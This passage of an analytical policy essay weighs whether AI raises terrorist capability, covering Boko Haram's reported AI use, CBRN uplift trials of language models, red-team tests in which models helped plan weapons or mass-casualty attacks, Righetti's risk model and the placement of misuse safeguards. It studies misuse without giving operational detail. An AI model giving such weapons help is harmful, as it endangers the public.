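Ten months before the Boko Haram study appeared, Wells described terrorists' adoption of AI as slow, "largely ad hoc and experimental". Much of that argument concerned propaganda. Between January and May 2025, AI-generated content featured in only about 2 percent of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities. The AI newsreaders of 2024 had attracted a lot of attention but hadn't become a standard way of making jihadist videos.

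Wells compared terrorists with organised criminals, who had adopted AI faster and with clearer results, especially in fraud. Cost, difficulty, and an organisation's age or hierarchy did not explain the difference well, since the tools were free and easy to use, and old, hierarchical criminal organisations had adopted them. Wells thought ideology might be one cause, because criminals care less about whether a tool is religiously or politically acceptable. Another possible cause was that AI had not yet helped terrorists much. A fraudster can send thousands of AI-written messages and profit if a handful work, while a terrorist group has much less use for text in bulk.

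Hegghammer had similarly suggested that jihadists had no operational need for generative AI. The Boko Haram interviews contradict this, at least for that movement. Its commanders evidently thought they had such a need and assigned people and money to meeting it.

Wells and Juelich disagree partly because they used different sources. Wells relied on public cases and extremists' online posts, whereas Juelich asked former members what went on inside the camps. Most of what the former members described had happened before Wells's article appeared, so a group could use AI routinely for at least a year without researchers seeing any public sign of it. That is a good reason to distrust any claim that a group doesn't use AI if the claim rests on nobody having caught it doing so.

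Replacing "terrorists are slow to adopt AI" with "terrorists routinely use AI" would also be a mistake. Boko Haram's factions are fighting a war, with commanders, camps, captured weapons and frequent operations in which to test advice. They also had trainers with links to the Islamic State. A teenager planning a school attack has none of this, and will probably use a chatbot much as other teenagers do. Foreign trainers may well have taught other movements too, but a study of one movement can't show how many.

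Wells also claimed that none of the public cases appeared to show AI providing a capability that would have been difficult to get in other ways, and this claim has held up better. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the man in Las Vegas was a decorated US Army Special Forces soldier, so he presumably had other ways to learn about explosives. The Boko Haram study doesn't refute Wells's claim, because frequent use of AI doesn't imply that it has a large effect.

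### What would they have done without AI?

Researchers can't answer that question from these sources, and risk uplift depends on the answer. They can count the harm that attackers did with AI, but not the harm the same attackers would have done without it. For example, cases in the Tech Against Terrorism tracker are linked to 70 deaths, and that total would be the same whether AI added deaths or prevented them. If the attackers would have killed 68 people without AI, it added two deaths. If half of them would have given up without it, it might have added 35. If AI gave some of them bad advice, and they would otherwise have killed 80 people, it prevented ten deaths.

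A chatbot could help an attacker even with information that is already online, because the attacker might not have found it otherwise. People settle for research that is good enough, as they do with weapons, and someone willing to spend two evenings on a plan may abandon it if the answers take two months to find. Schuurman and colleagues argued that people tend to lose the motivation to attack when they stop believing that it is possible. A chatbot that patiently answers questions could sustain that belief using only public information.

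AI can also work against the attacker, because a chatbot can be wrong and a long conversation about an attack can become evidence. Some of the plots in these collections may have failed partly because of what the plotters typed to a chatbot. Researchers choose cases in which AI use was discovered, so they will tend to miss people who got useful help and left no trace, and people who gave up after a chatbot refused.

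Laboratory trials have a comparison group, but their participants aren't attackers. A study of real attackers could approximate a comparison group by using differences in when they were trained. Boko Haram's commanders didn't all receive AI training at once, so a researcher with good records could check whether a commander's attacks became deadlier after the training, compared with those of commanders who had not yet had it. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the group chose whom to train and probably picked its more promising people.

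In countries with few attacks, the numbers are too small to show reliably whether attackers have become more capable. Suppose a country has 20 bomb plots a year and attackers carry out about five of them, or 26 percent, the share in START's data. With no change in attackers' ability, chance would still produce eight or more completed attacks in about one year in eight, although a rise from five to eight would look alarming. If AI raised bomb plotters' success rate by half, it might take years of attacks for the records to show it.

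## Whether AI could make a sophisticated attack the easy choice

Step 3 of the argument says that AI won't change which means of attack are easiest. Attack records would be slow to show such a change, so step 3 needs other evidence. The main objection to step 3 relies on step 2. If attackers choose the easiest method that serves their aims, a tool that makes a hard method easy will lead some of them to use it.

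On this view, attackers who prefer easy methods avoid sophisticated weapons only while those weapons are hard to make or use. If that changed, the same preference would lead attackers to choose them, as may have happened with the anthrax letters.

The logic is sound, so the question is whether AI really does make hard methods easy. People who say so can mean three different things:

- AI makes a method possible for people who couldn't have managed it at all.
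- AI makes a method easier than it used to be.
- AI makes a method easier than the alternatives.

An attacker who wants the least effort will switch to a method only if it becomes easier than the alternatives. Nearly all the experiments instead test whether AI makes a method easier than it used to be.

### Why good advice may not change the order

The effort a method takes has two parts:

effort = working out what to do + doing it

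Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider needs 400 hours to figure out a sophisticated attack and 600 to carry it out, while a crude attack takes 5 hours to figure out and 15 to carry out. A perfect adviser would eliminate the time spent figuring out either attack, leaving 600 hours of work for the sophisticated one and 15 for the crude one. The sophisticated attack would be much easier than before, but still far harder than the crude one. Advice can't change which attack is easier as long as the physical work of the sophisticated attack takes more effort than figuring out and carrying out the crude one.

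These sums combine two common replies to the objection, that information is only one barrier and that AI eases crude attacks too. The reply about information is much stronger than the one about crude attacks, because a stabbing takes so little planning that AI could save hardly any effort. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) judges that AI help with planning will probably raise both the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism and their success rate. It considers an increase in severity only a realistic possibility, because the physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain. These judgements cover the direction of each change, not its size.

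The result is different for people who have access but lack expertise. A laboratory employee might need the same 400 hours to work out a sophisticated attack but only 10 hours to carry it out, because their employer already supplies the equipment and materials. Perfect advice would eliminate the 400 hours, making the sophisticated attack easier than the crude one, at 10 hours compared with 15. Someone like Ivins, who had both expertise and access, would gain much less from the advice.

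Attackers who want mass casualties and think a gun or a knife can't achieve that also face a different choice. Without the hard method, they would have to settle for less or give up, so AI might lead them to attempt it merely by making it possible, or by making it look possible.

A third reply is that attackers may care more about reliability than effect. In the earlier two-method example, the attacker who insisted on an even chance of success ignored an improvement that made another attacker switch methods. How much protection this preference for reliability provides therefore depends on how many attackers think each way, which nobody knows.

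### Trials of planning

The best-known early experiment found no significant gain from AI. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the RAND Corporation, had 15 teams of researchers play attackers and plan a biological attack. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four teams had only the internet, and 11 also had one of two language models. Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for its biological and its operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the two:

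viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan with a 9 and a 1 therefore scores 3, although its ordinary average is 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either half of the plan is unworkable.

The difference in viability between teams with and without AI had a p-value of 0.64. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. But four internet-only teams are too few to detect a moderate gain, and Mouton and colleagues thought that who was on each team probably mattered much more than access to AI. The models dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

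Later trials with newer models found large gains on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI did better on seven of eight sets of tasks and were more confident in their answers. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed, but they often scored lower than the AI models did on their own.

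The largest planning trial covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied 527 non-experts using either public tools or an unreleased Amazon model. Some had AI from the start, some never had it, and others wrote a plan without AI one day and revised it with AI the next. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

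The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10 percent of the scoring scale for both new and revised plans. Only radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Such a strict test makes false alarms less likely, but it could miss a real gain that was smaller or that helped with only one kind of planning.

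Experts also estimated how likely each AI-assisted plan was to end with the weapon being used. The more pessimistic panel's average was 7 percent for biological plans and 23 percent for radiological ones. An attacker who wanted an even chance of success would reject both. But these are guesses about plans that nobody carried out, for people who may not have intended to hurt anyone.

Until recently, AI developers rarely published trials of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic, in which participants spent up to two days on a plan. Anthropic reported two more trials in its April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. The participants this time were biologists with PhD-level training. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, about 1.7 times the 0.37 average of those with only the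 internet.

Even among these experts, nobody produced a complete protocol. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card, reports that people using the new model for a virology task averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier model. The improvement still matters because trained biologists are much closer than novices to the point where a sophisticated method might become the easy choice.

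The newest trial shows how much a model's test scores can differ from its users' results. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam scored 61 percent on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens, where 31 percent is enough to beat the median expert. But when ten people without a scientific education spent five hours using Beam to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, nine scored zero. Some of those zeros may be due to Beam's refusals rather than its users' limits.

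Ten others used a rival model, Kimi K3. Eight of them scored zero, and one scored 56, about 85 percent of the group's combined total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group without AI. The one high score also matters more than the median of zero in both groups, because a rare danger depends on unusual people. One high scorer in ten is compatible with a true share of high scorers anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

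### A trial in a real laboratory

Planning trials can't show whether people could follow their own plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial that addresses this. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus, using a harmless one. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

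Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence. The researchers had expected about 40 percent of the AI group and 19 percent of the others to finish. With so few successes, the result gives almost no information about the size of any effect, and the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of finishing.

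A later analysis that pooled all the tasks was more favourable to AI. It estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 (a moderate handicap) to 2.62 (a large advantage). If such gains applied to a whole attack, some would be too small to make anyone in the two-method example switch, but others would be large enough to make the attacker who picks the highest value do so.

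People with AI also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher with AI than without it. This is some evidence that AI makes difficult work easier. The effect could matter more for an attacker with years to spend than it did for the volunteers, who had eight weeks.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge. Their report, also for RAND, came out two months before Hong and colleagues'. They found in long conversations with three models from 2024 that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. They conclude that AI can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

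No novice tried to follow that guidance, so the conversations show that a model can describe the steps but not that someone could carry them out. The laboratory trial is better evidence on that, and most of its participants failed with newer models. But the trial also gives Brent and McKelvey some support. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on practised skill. On one task that nearly everyone failed, the models often gave wrong information. A lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain those errors, and newer models may make fewer of them.

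Brent and McKelvey also cite the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His case is good evidence that a determined amateur can master a difficult process from written material without AI, but much weaker evidence that such people will prefer difficult methods, because he also used guns. In July 2011 his bomb killed eight people in Oslo, and he then shot dead 69 others.

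### What volunteers can't show

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories, because the two measure different abilities. Extrapolating from any of these trials to real attacks raises the same problem.

The biggest omission is that participants could not choose their type of weapon. Gupta and colleagues describe an attack as a chain of stages that begins with picking a type of weapon, an agent and a target, but they made all three decisions for their participants. RAND likewise told every team to plan a biological attack. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it means that no participant could reject a difficult method and pick a gun or a knife instead, as most real attackers seem to do.

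The other differences don't all point the same way:

| | In most trials | For a real attacker | Likely error in the trial's estimate of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and workspace | Supplied or imaginary | Hard to get | Too high |
| Secrecy | Unnecessary | Essential | Too high |
| Time | Hours to weeks | Possibly years | Too low |
| Partners | None | Sometimes a group | Too low for groups |
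| AI models | Current at the time | Possibly much newer | Too low |
| Motivation | Pay or curiosity | Grievance or belief | Unclear |

The effect of motivation is unclear because commitment can make someone persist, but it doesn't make them patient or careful. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders were committed enough to kill but ignored their own test results. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 volunteers left early or missed too many sessions, although the researchers paid them and offered a bonus for finishing.

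Planning trials are also an unreliable guide to behaviour because AI can affect people's confidence. Novices who used AI for computer-based tasks felt more confident in their answers. In the laboratory, people with AI came to think it less useful over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. An attacker who has only talked to a chatbot may therefore overrate a sophisticated method and choose it, even though AI has not made it easy.

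Researchers could study this choice safely with harmless tasks. For example, they could offer a small payment for an easy task and a large one for a difficult task, then check whether people with access to AI are more likely to attempt the difficult one. The experiment would not reveal anything about violent motives.

### Three readings of the same history

In May 2026, Glazzard and colleagues argued that generative AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient but doesn't transform what terrorists can do. They point out that there is little evidence that anyone has turned a chatbot's answer into a workable new method of attack, and that CBRN weapons still take a great deal of skill. They also worry about overestimating the threat, because money and attention spent on a hypothetical AI-enabled attack are not available for other counter-terrorism work, and public alarm can reinforce itself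 until the danger seems far better established than it is.

Glazzard and colleagues' account of the evidence fits the trials well, which mostly found modest gains or none outside written and computer-based tasks. Their contrast between efficiency and transformation is weaker, because a large enough gain in efficiency could change which method an attacker picks if the attacker chooses by effort. They are right that nobody has shown such a gain, but calling the effect "efficiency" doesn't rule one out.

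Adam Hadley, of Tech Against Terrorism, replied in July, agreeing with nearly all of their reasoning about what terrorists like but arguing that an AI model without safeguards has those qualities. It is cheap, simple to use, adaptable and hard to detect, and no company can watch the user or withdraw access. Hadley argues that a preference for mundane tools should therefore make people more worried about such models. Hadley also reports a pilot test of 27 models in which about a third of nearly 2,500 responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack.

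Hadley is probably right that attackers will adopt AI, and the Boko Haram interviews suggest that some already have. But this doesn't show that they will choose sophisticated attacks, because a chatbot can be cheap and simple to use while the attack it describes remains expensive and difficult. Hadley shows that attackers will find AI advice convenient, but they could use it for bombs and shootings. Hadley focuses mostly on individuals who radicalise themselves, for whom many small pieces of help and encouragement can add up. Hadley also thinks that speculative catastrophes absorb too much of the money for AI safety, a point on which the two sides are closer than their exchange suggests.

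Bergen, writing in September, accepts that after 2001 officials exaggerated the danger of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, but attributes the terrorists' failures to high barriers and expects AI and synthetic biology to lower them. Part of Bergen's case is that the warnings now come from the AI industry instead of politicians. R&D World reports, for instance, that Anthropic acknowledges its Claude Fable 5.1 model could make it easier for someone with a basic technical background to produce chemical or biological weapons.

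Developers know their models well, so their warnings are useful evidence that a method is becoming easier or possible for more people, but they have no special knowledge of which weapon an attacker would choose.

Bergen's scientific evidence is more worrying. In August 2026, Stanford researchers announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them dangerous to people. Bergen notes that making a new virus still takes special laboratories and highly complex work. But AI is starting to do some of the specialist computer work as well as give advice. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can begin to operate specialist biology software. They think this could reduce the expertise needed to use it.

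An agent that does the computer work could avoid many of the mistakes novices make when they try to use a chatbot's answers, but someone would still have to do the laboratory work. In the invented example, AI would have to cut the 600 hours of physical work by more than 97 percent before an outsider looking for the least effort would prefer the sophisticated attack. Someone who already had a laboratory, or who wanted mass casualties above all else, might prefer it after a much smaller cut.

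## How to include attacker choice in an estimate of AI uplift

The harm AI adds depends on both how many people attempt an attack and how capable they are, but developers mostly measure capability uplift. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests this is because nobody has reliable estimates of the risk of rare, severe events such as CBRN attacks, whereas a trial can at least measure how well people perform.

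Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a model's dangerous abilities as a hazard (the engineering term for a potential source of harm), the release of a weapon as a separate event, and the deaths as the consequence of that event. Estimating deaths from the hazard requires assumptions about people, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that researchers had no detailed theory or data on how one leads to the other.

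### The chain from ability to harm

Splitting the number of attackers in the earlier formula for expected harm into two factors makes those assumptions visible:

expected harm per year = people with the means × share who try this method × chance of success × harm per success

An estimate of AI uplift includes attacker choice as the share of people who try a given method. That share depends on how many people want to kill and how many of them would choose that method over a gun, a knife or a bomb. Uplift trials measure neither, because the researchers assign the task.

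AI can affect each factor differently. Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that AI will raise attackers' success rate in the near term than that it will lead to more attempts, since motivation and organisation still limit who tries. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that AI could also make people more willing to attack, by hiding their identity and distancing them psychologically from their victims. That seems more relevant to drones and cyberattacks than to advice from a chatbot.

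Forecasters expect an uplift in capability to produce a smaller uplift in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they considered a hypothetical repeat of the eight-week laboratory trial that found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One possible reason is that novices account for only part of the risk. If they caused a quarter of it, a fivefold increase in the risk from novices would double the total (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2).

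Models of cyberattacks use similar chains. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates AI's effect on the chance of success from its effects on the number of attacks and the size of the victims attackers can target. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds up the harm from every route of attack, with and without AI. If an attacker switches methods, the harm from one route should then decrease and the harm from another increase, and an analyst who models only one route will miss the decrease.

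### A lone actor and an epidemic

Righetti applies a chain like this to one scenario, in which a single person or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The estimate assumes a hypothetical AI that has been shown in a trial to enable an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory, and that can also help write a satisfactory attack plan. The actual laboratory trial, which used models from summer 2025, found no such increase.

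The table gives Righetti's point estimates, with an arrow wherever AI changes one. It covers only people who could afford the project. Each figure in the last row is the product of the figures above it.

| | Biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
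| Could also manage the rest of the attack | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Resulting yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |

For graduates without AI, the yearly chance is 20,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.00000003 × 0.2, which is about 0.0004, or 0.04 percent. Adding the three groups gives a yearly chance of about 0.17 percent without AI and 1.4 percent with it. Righetti reports 0.15 percent and about 1 percent. Those figures come from 100,000 simulations that each draw every factor at random from its range, so they needn't match a calculation from rounded point values.

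The report's summary table mislabels the 67 and 33 percent figures as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". They are success rates, according to the body of the report. Reading the label literally would give about 2.4 percent with AI instead of 1.4. The body also gives 26 percent for non-experts where the summary has 33, and using 26 would lower the two totals to about 0.16 and 1.1 percent. Both discrepancies are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

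AI also changes who the likely attacker is. Biologists make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for about 70 percent of the risk without AI. When AI is available, science and engineering graduates account for over 60 percent. This fits a more abstract model in *Who Should We Fear More*, in which powerful actors are the most likely source of a biological release that takes many steps. As the number of steps falls, weaker but far more numerous actors can quickly become the more likely source.

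Righetti asked six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records to review the model and give their own estimates. The table shows median answers, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| | Yearly chance without AI | Yearly chance with AI | Deaths a year without AI | Deaths a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
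| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before answering. Some individual ranges didn't overlap. The experts' medians are also hard to reconcile, since the chance of an epidemic triples while deaths rise by only 40 percent. That can happen when each median comes from a different person's answer.

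*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a larger survey that didn't show people an answer before asking for theirs. In it, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached several hypothetical abilities. This is a fivefold rise, while Righetti's was sevenfold. But Righetti used this survey as evidence and recruited the five forecasters from it, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent.

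### How many people would try

The share of people who try is the least certain number in the model. Righetti's figure for science graduates is 0.03 per million a year, or about one person in 33 million. It falls between rough estimates of about 0.01 per million, based on past CBRN cases in which a science graduate might plausibly have wanted an epidemic weapon, and about 0.1 per million, based on assassination attempts on US presidents. Survey answers for the same group ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, and Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question.

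A rough check suggests that even the low figures might be too high. If the model's shares applied to everyone in it, including the great majority who couldn't make a virus, about 2.6 people a year would try. The main CBRN database has fewer than two biological events a year that involve anything other than a toxin, even though it counts much vaguer plots. Perhaps the gap exists because people who would fail seldom start, or because most attempts stay hidden, or both. Righetti notes that public sources show about one ricin incident every three years in the United States, while some specialists believe more than ten people a year intend to use it.

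The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues for a much larger pool of potential attackers. It claims that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because of technical limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Aum Shinrikyo's history shows that such people exist, but it is little evidence of how many there are.

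Righetti assumes that the share of non-experts who try doubles once AI helps, because he reasons that more people will attempt something if they know their chance of success has risen a lot. If that share stays fixed, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 0.8 percent instead of 1.4 percent. This guess about attackers' choices therefore accounts for nearly half of the increase. One reviewer kept the share fixed because raising it seemed too speculative, and two others had the same doubt. Another expected the share to rise for everyone, most of all for science graduates.

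Doubling is a reasonable placeholder, but people who settle for a good enough method won't switch to a harder one because it has improved slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year set out to kill a crowd. One is fixated on a sophisticated method and will try it whatever the odds. Nine more would try it if it had at least a 10 percent chance of working, and another 90 if it had at least a 50 percent chance. The other 900 would use ordinary weapons regardless.

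| Chance that the sophisticated method works | People who try it | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |

Raising ability from 2 to 5 percent multiplies successes by 2.5, the same factor as the rise in ability, because the share of people who try stays the same. Raising it from 2 to 10 percent multiplies ability by 5 but successes by 50, because ten times as many people try. Assuming that the share who try always doubles would therefore overestimate successes after the small improvement and greatly underestimate them after the large one.

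False confidence would also add to the harm. If a chatbot wrongly convinced people that the 2 percent method worked 10 percent of the time, ten people would try it and expected successes would rise tenfold, to 0.2, without any capability uplift.

A full estimate also has to subtract the deaths that the switchers would otherwise have caused. If each of the nine would have killed four people on average with a gun, their switch prevents 36 deaths. At a 10 percent chance of success, AI then increases total deaths only if a successful sophisticated attack kills more than about 37 people. The subtraction makes little difference for an epidemic, but for a poison that usually kills one or two people, it could turn the estimated increase in deaths into a decrease.

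In Righetti's simulations, raising both ability and willingness to attack increases expected deaths by more than the two separate effects combined. If the share of science graduates who could make a virus rises to 10 percent and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share who would try rises, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

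### How long attackers keep going

A sophisticated attack takes time, and people give up. Righetti estimates that, after the first month, about half of the remaining attackers drop out with each doubling of the time a project needs. As a formula:

share still working after t months = 1 ÷ t

If half of the people stay through each doubling of time, then of 100 who put in one month, about 50 would last two months, 25 would last four and 8 would last a year. Righetti's range for that share is 35 to 70 percent, which would leave between 2 and 29 people after a year.

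The evidence for this curve is thin but fairly consistent. In the large survey, experts and forecasters thought that half of lone attackers would spend at least three months on a biological weapon and that 8 percent would spend a year. Of 13 real CBRN plots, at least 23 percent lasted a year, and many of the others ended in arrest rather than loss of interest. Righetti also looked at dieting trials, New Year's resolutions and online courses, which at least show how quickly people abandon their plans. Case histories probably overstate persistence, because someone who loses interest after three weeks leaves no record, but people drawn to biological weapons may be unusually stubborn. The curve also fits lone actors better than groups, which can replace members who leave.

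Righetti's example shows why speed matters. Ten people are willing to spend a month on a weapon, and two of them would spend three months. One attempt takes a month and has a 10 percent chance of success, while three attempts give a 50 percent chance. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. If AI lets people fit three attempts into one month, all ten have a 50 percent chance, and expected successes rise to 5.

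Suppose instead that AI saves only a fifth of the time, so that an attempt takes 24 days. The eight impatient people still have time for only one attempt in their month, and the two patient ones still have time for only three in their longer period. Expected successes therefore stay at 1.8, whereas the larger saving nearly triples them.

The drop-out curve is smoother than that, but small time savings still have little effect. Cutting a 12-month project by a tenth raises the share of people who last from 8.3 to 9.3 percent, or one extra person in every hundred who start. Cutting it to three months raises the share to 33 percent, or 25 extra people in every hundred. Since very few people start, one more in a hundred may make no difference for decades.

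Large savings could also lead some people to choose the method over a knife attack. Righetti already includes persistence in the share of people who could make a virus, so an analyst who also multiplied by the drop-out rate would count it twice.

### Many small attacks or one large one

The last step of the argument about crude attacks, step 4, is that most of the harm AI adds will come through them. Terrorism killed an average of about 6,800 people a year between 1970 and 2019, nearly all of them by conventional means. AI would add about 680 deaths a year if it made such attacks 10 percent deadlier overall, and about 6,800 if it doubled their toll.

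Righetti assumes that an epidemic started by a lone actor would kill 2.5 million people on average, within a range from 100,000 to 10 million. On the point estimates above, AI raises the yearly chance of such an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, adding about 30,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti's headline figure is 12,000 because it is the difference between the medians of two sets of simulations, and a few enormous simulated epidemics raise the average well above the median. Expected harm is an average, so 30,000, though rough, is the better figure to compare with the toll of ordinary attacks.

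Even 12,000 is more than the whole yearly toll of terrorism, so if the model is about right, step 4 is wrong. But the result is proportional to the share of people who try:

| Share who try, compared with Righetti's estimate | Extra expected deaths a year from epidemics |
|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 300,000 |
| The same | 30,000 |
| One tenth | 3,000 |
| One hundredth | 300 |

Righetti's range for biologists and science graduates runs from a tenth of the central estimate to ten times it. At the low end, epidemics still add more deaths than a 10 percent rise in ordinary terrorism would, but fewer than a doubling would. At a hundredth of the central estimate, step 4 holds in both cases. The estimate of harm per epidemic matters just as much. In another of Righetti's scenarios, where AI also helps identify a more dangerous virus, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1 to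 1.3 percent, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

To match 680 extra deaths a year, AI would have to add 0.027 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, or about one such epidemic every 3,700 years. To match 6,800, it would have to add about one every 370 years. Nobody has observed either rate, or could within a lifetime. The 35 years of attack records without a mass-casualty biological attack rule out only yearly chances above roughly 9 percent, over 30 times the higher of the two rates.

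Experience with AI is unlikely to settle the matter soon, either. Even if the yearly chance really rose to 1.4 percent, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic would be 87 percent.

The comparison is also incomplete, because terrorism figures omit most school shootings and ordinary murders, in which AI could also play a part, and Righetti's model omits chemical weapons, organised groups and states. Righetti argues, however, that most other biological attacks would be unlikely to add as much harm, because reaching 1,000 deaths a year would take more than ten attacks that each killed over 100 people.

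### Can anyone put numbers on this?

Specialists have long disagreed about whether calculations like these make sense for terrorism. Attacks are rare and the inputs are mostly judgements, so a figure such as 0.15 percent can look much better founded than it is. Righetti's reply is to keep the model simple enough for people to change the inputs, publish wide ranges, and discuss the reasoning alongside the numbers. Anyone deciding whether to release an AI model relies on some estimate of the risk, even if they refuse to state one.

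That is a good reason to use the model to find out which assumptions matter, but a less convincing reason to use its result to set a threshold. Anterola and colleagues use the same kind of chain to identify what evidence is missing, and conclude that the evidence on biological attacks is too thin to support a number at all. Some decisions don't need much precision, though. Righetti concludes that the extra deaths would count as severe harm under OpenAI's safety framework, whose definition includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Removing the guess that AI doubles the share of non-experts who try would roughly halve the 12,000 extra deaths, but wouldn't change that conclusion.

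Another objection is that the model uses a fixed yearly rate for attackers, although Righetti acknowledges that terrorism comes in waves and that publicity can produce imitators. Rerunning the model with a higher share shows the effect of a wave but can't predict when one will start.

Another criticism is that the field focuses too much on lone terrorists with a virus and neglects states and terrorist groups. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, both argue this, and the blogger almauroni quotes them approvingly in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Righetti chose lone non-experts because experts and well-resourced groups can plausibly make such a virus already, so AI should add less to what they can do. That is a sound reason to study lone actors first, but an estimate for one kind of attacker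 can't be used as the total.

An estimate may omit some dangers because nobody has thought of them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do part of this for a federal terrorism insurance programme, which asks them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive bomb in Atlanta. The two jobs should be kept separate because people who have just imagined a disaster in vivid detail are poor judges of its likelihood. But the underwriters would still have to guess how many people would attempt each attack.

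Righetti expects that guess to be harder to improve than the other inputs. Government agencies may do better than outside researchers because they have private information about plots that never became public.

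## Where safeguards against misuse should be placed

Nobody knows how many people would attempt a mass-casualty attack if AI made one easier, but developers and governments still have to decide where to put safeguards. They can restrict what a model answers, vet the people who use it, or watch for suspicious accounts and report them. Outside the AI system, they can control materials or protect likely targets.

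| Safeguard | Effect on crude attacks | Effect on sophisticated attacks | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | Little for knives and vehicles, more for bombs | Large if the attacker lacks knowledge | Unanswered questions |
| User vetting and tiered access | Almost none | Large for outsiders, small for insiders | Applications, delays and exclusion |
| Account monitoring and police reports | Potentially large | Potentially large, especially for long projects | Less privacy and some false suspicion |
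| Controls on materials and DNA orders | Some for bombs and guns, none for knives | Large for outsiders | Paperwork and delays |
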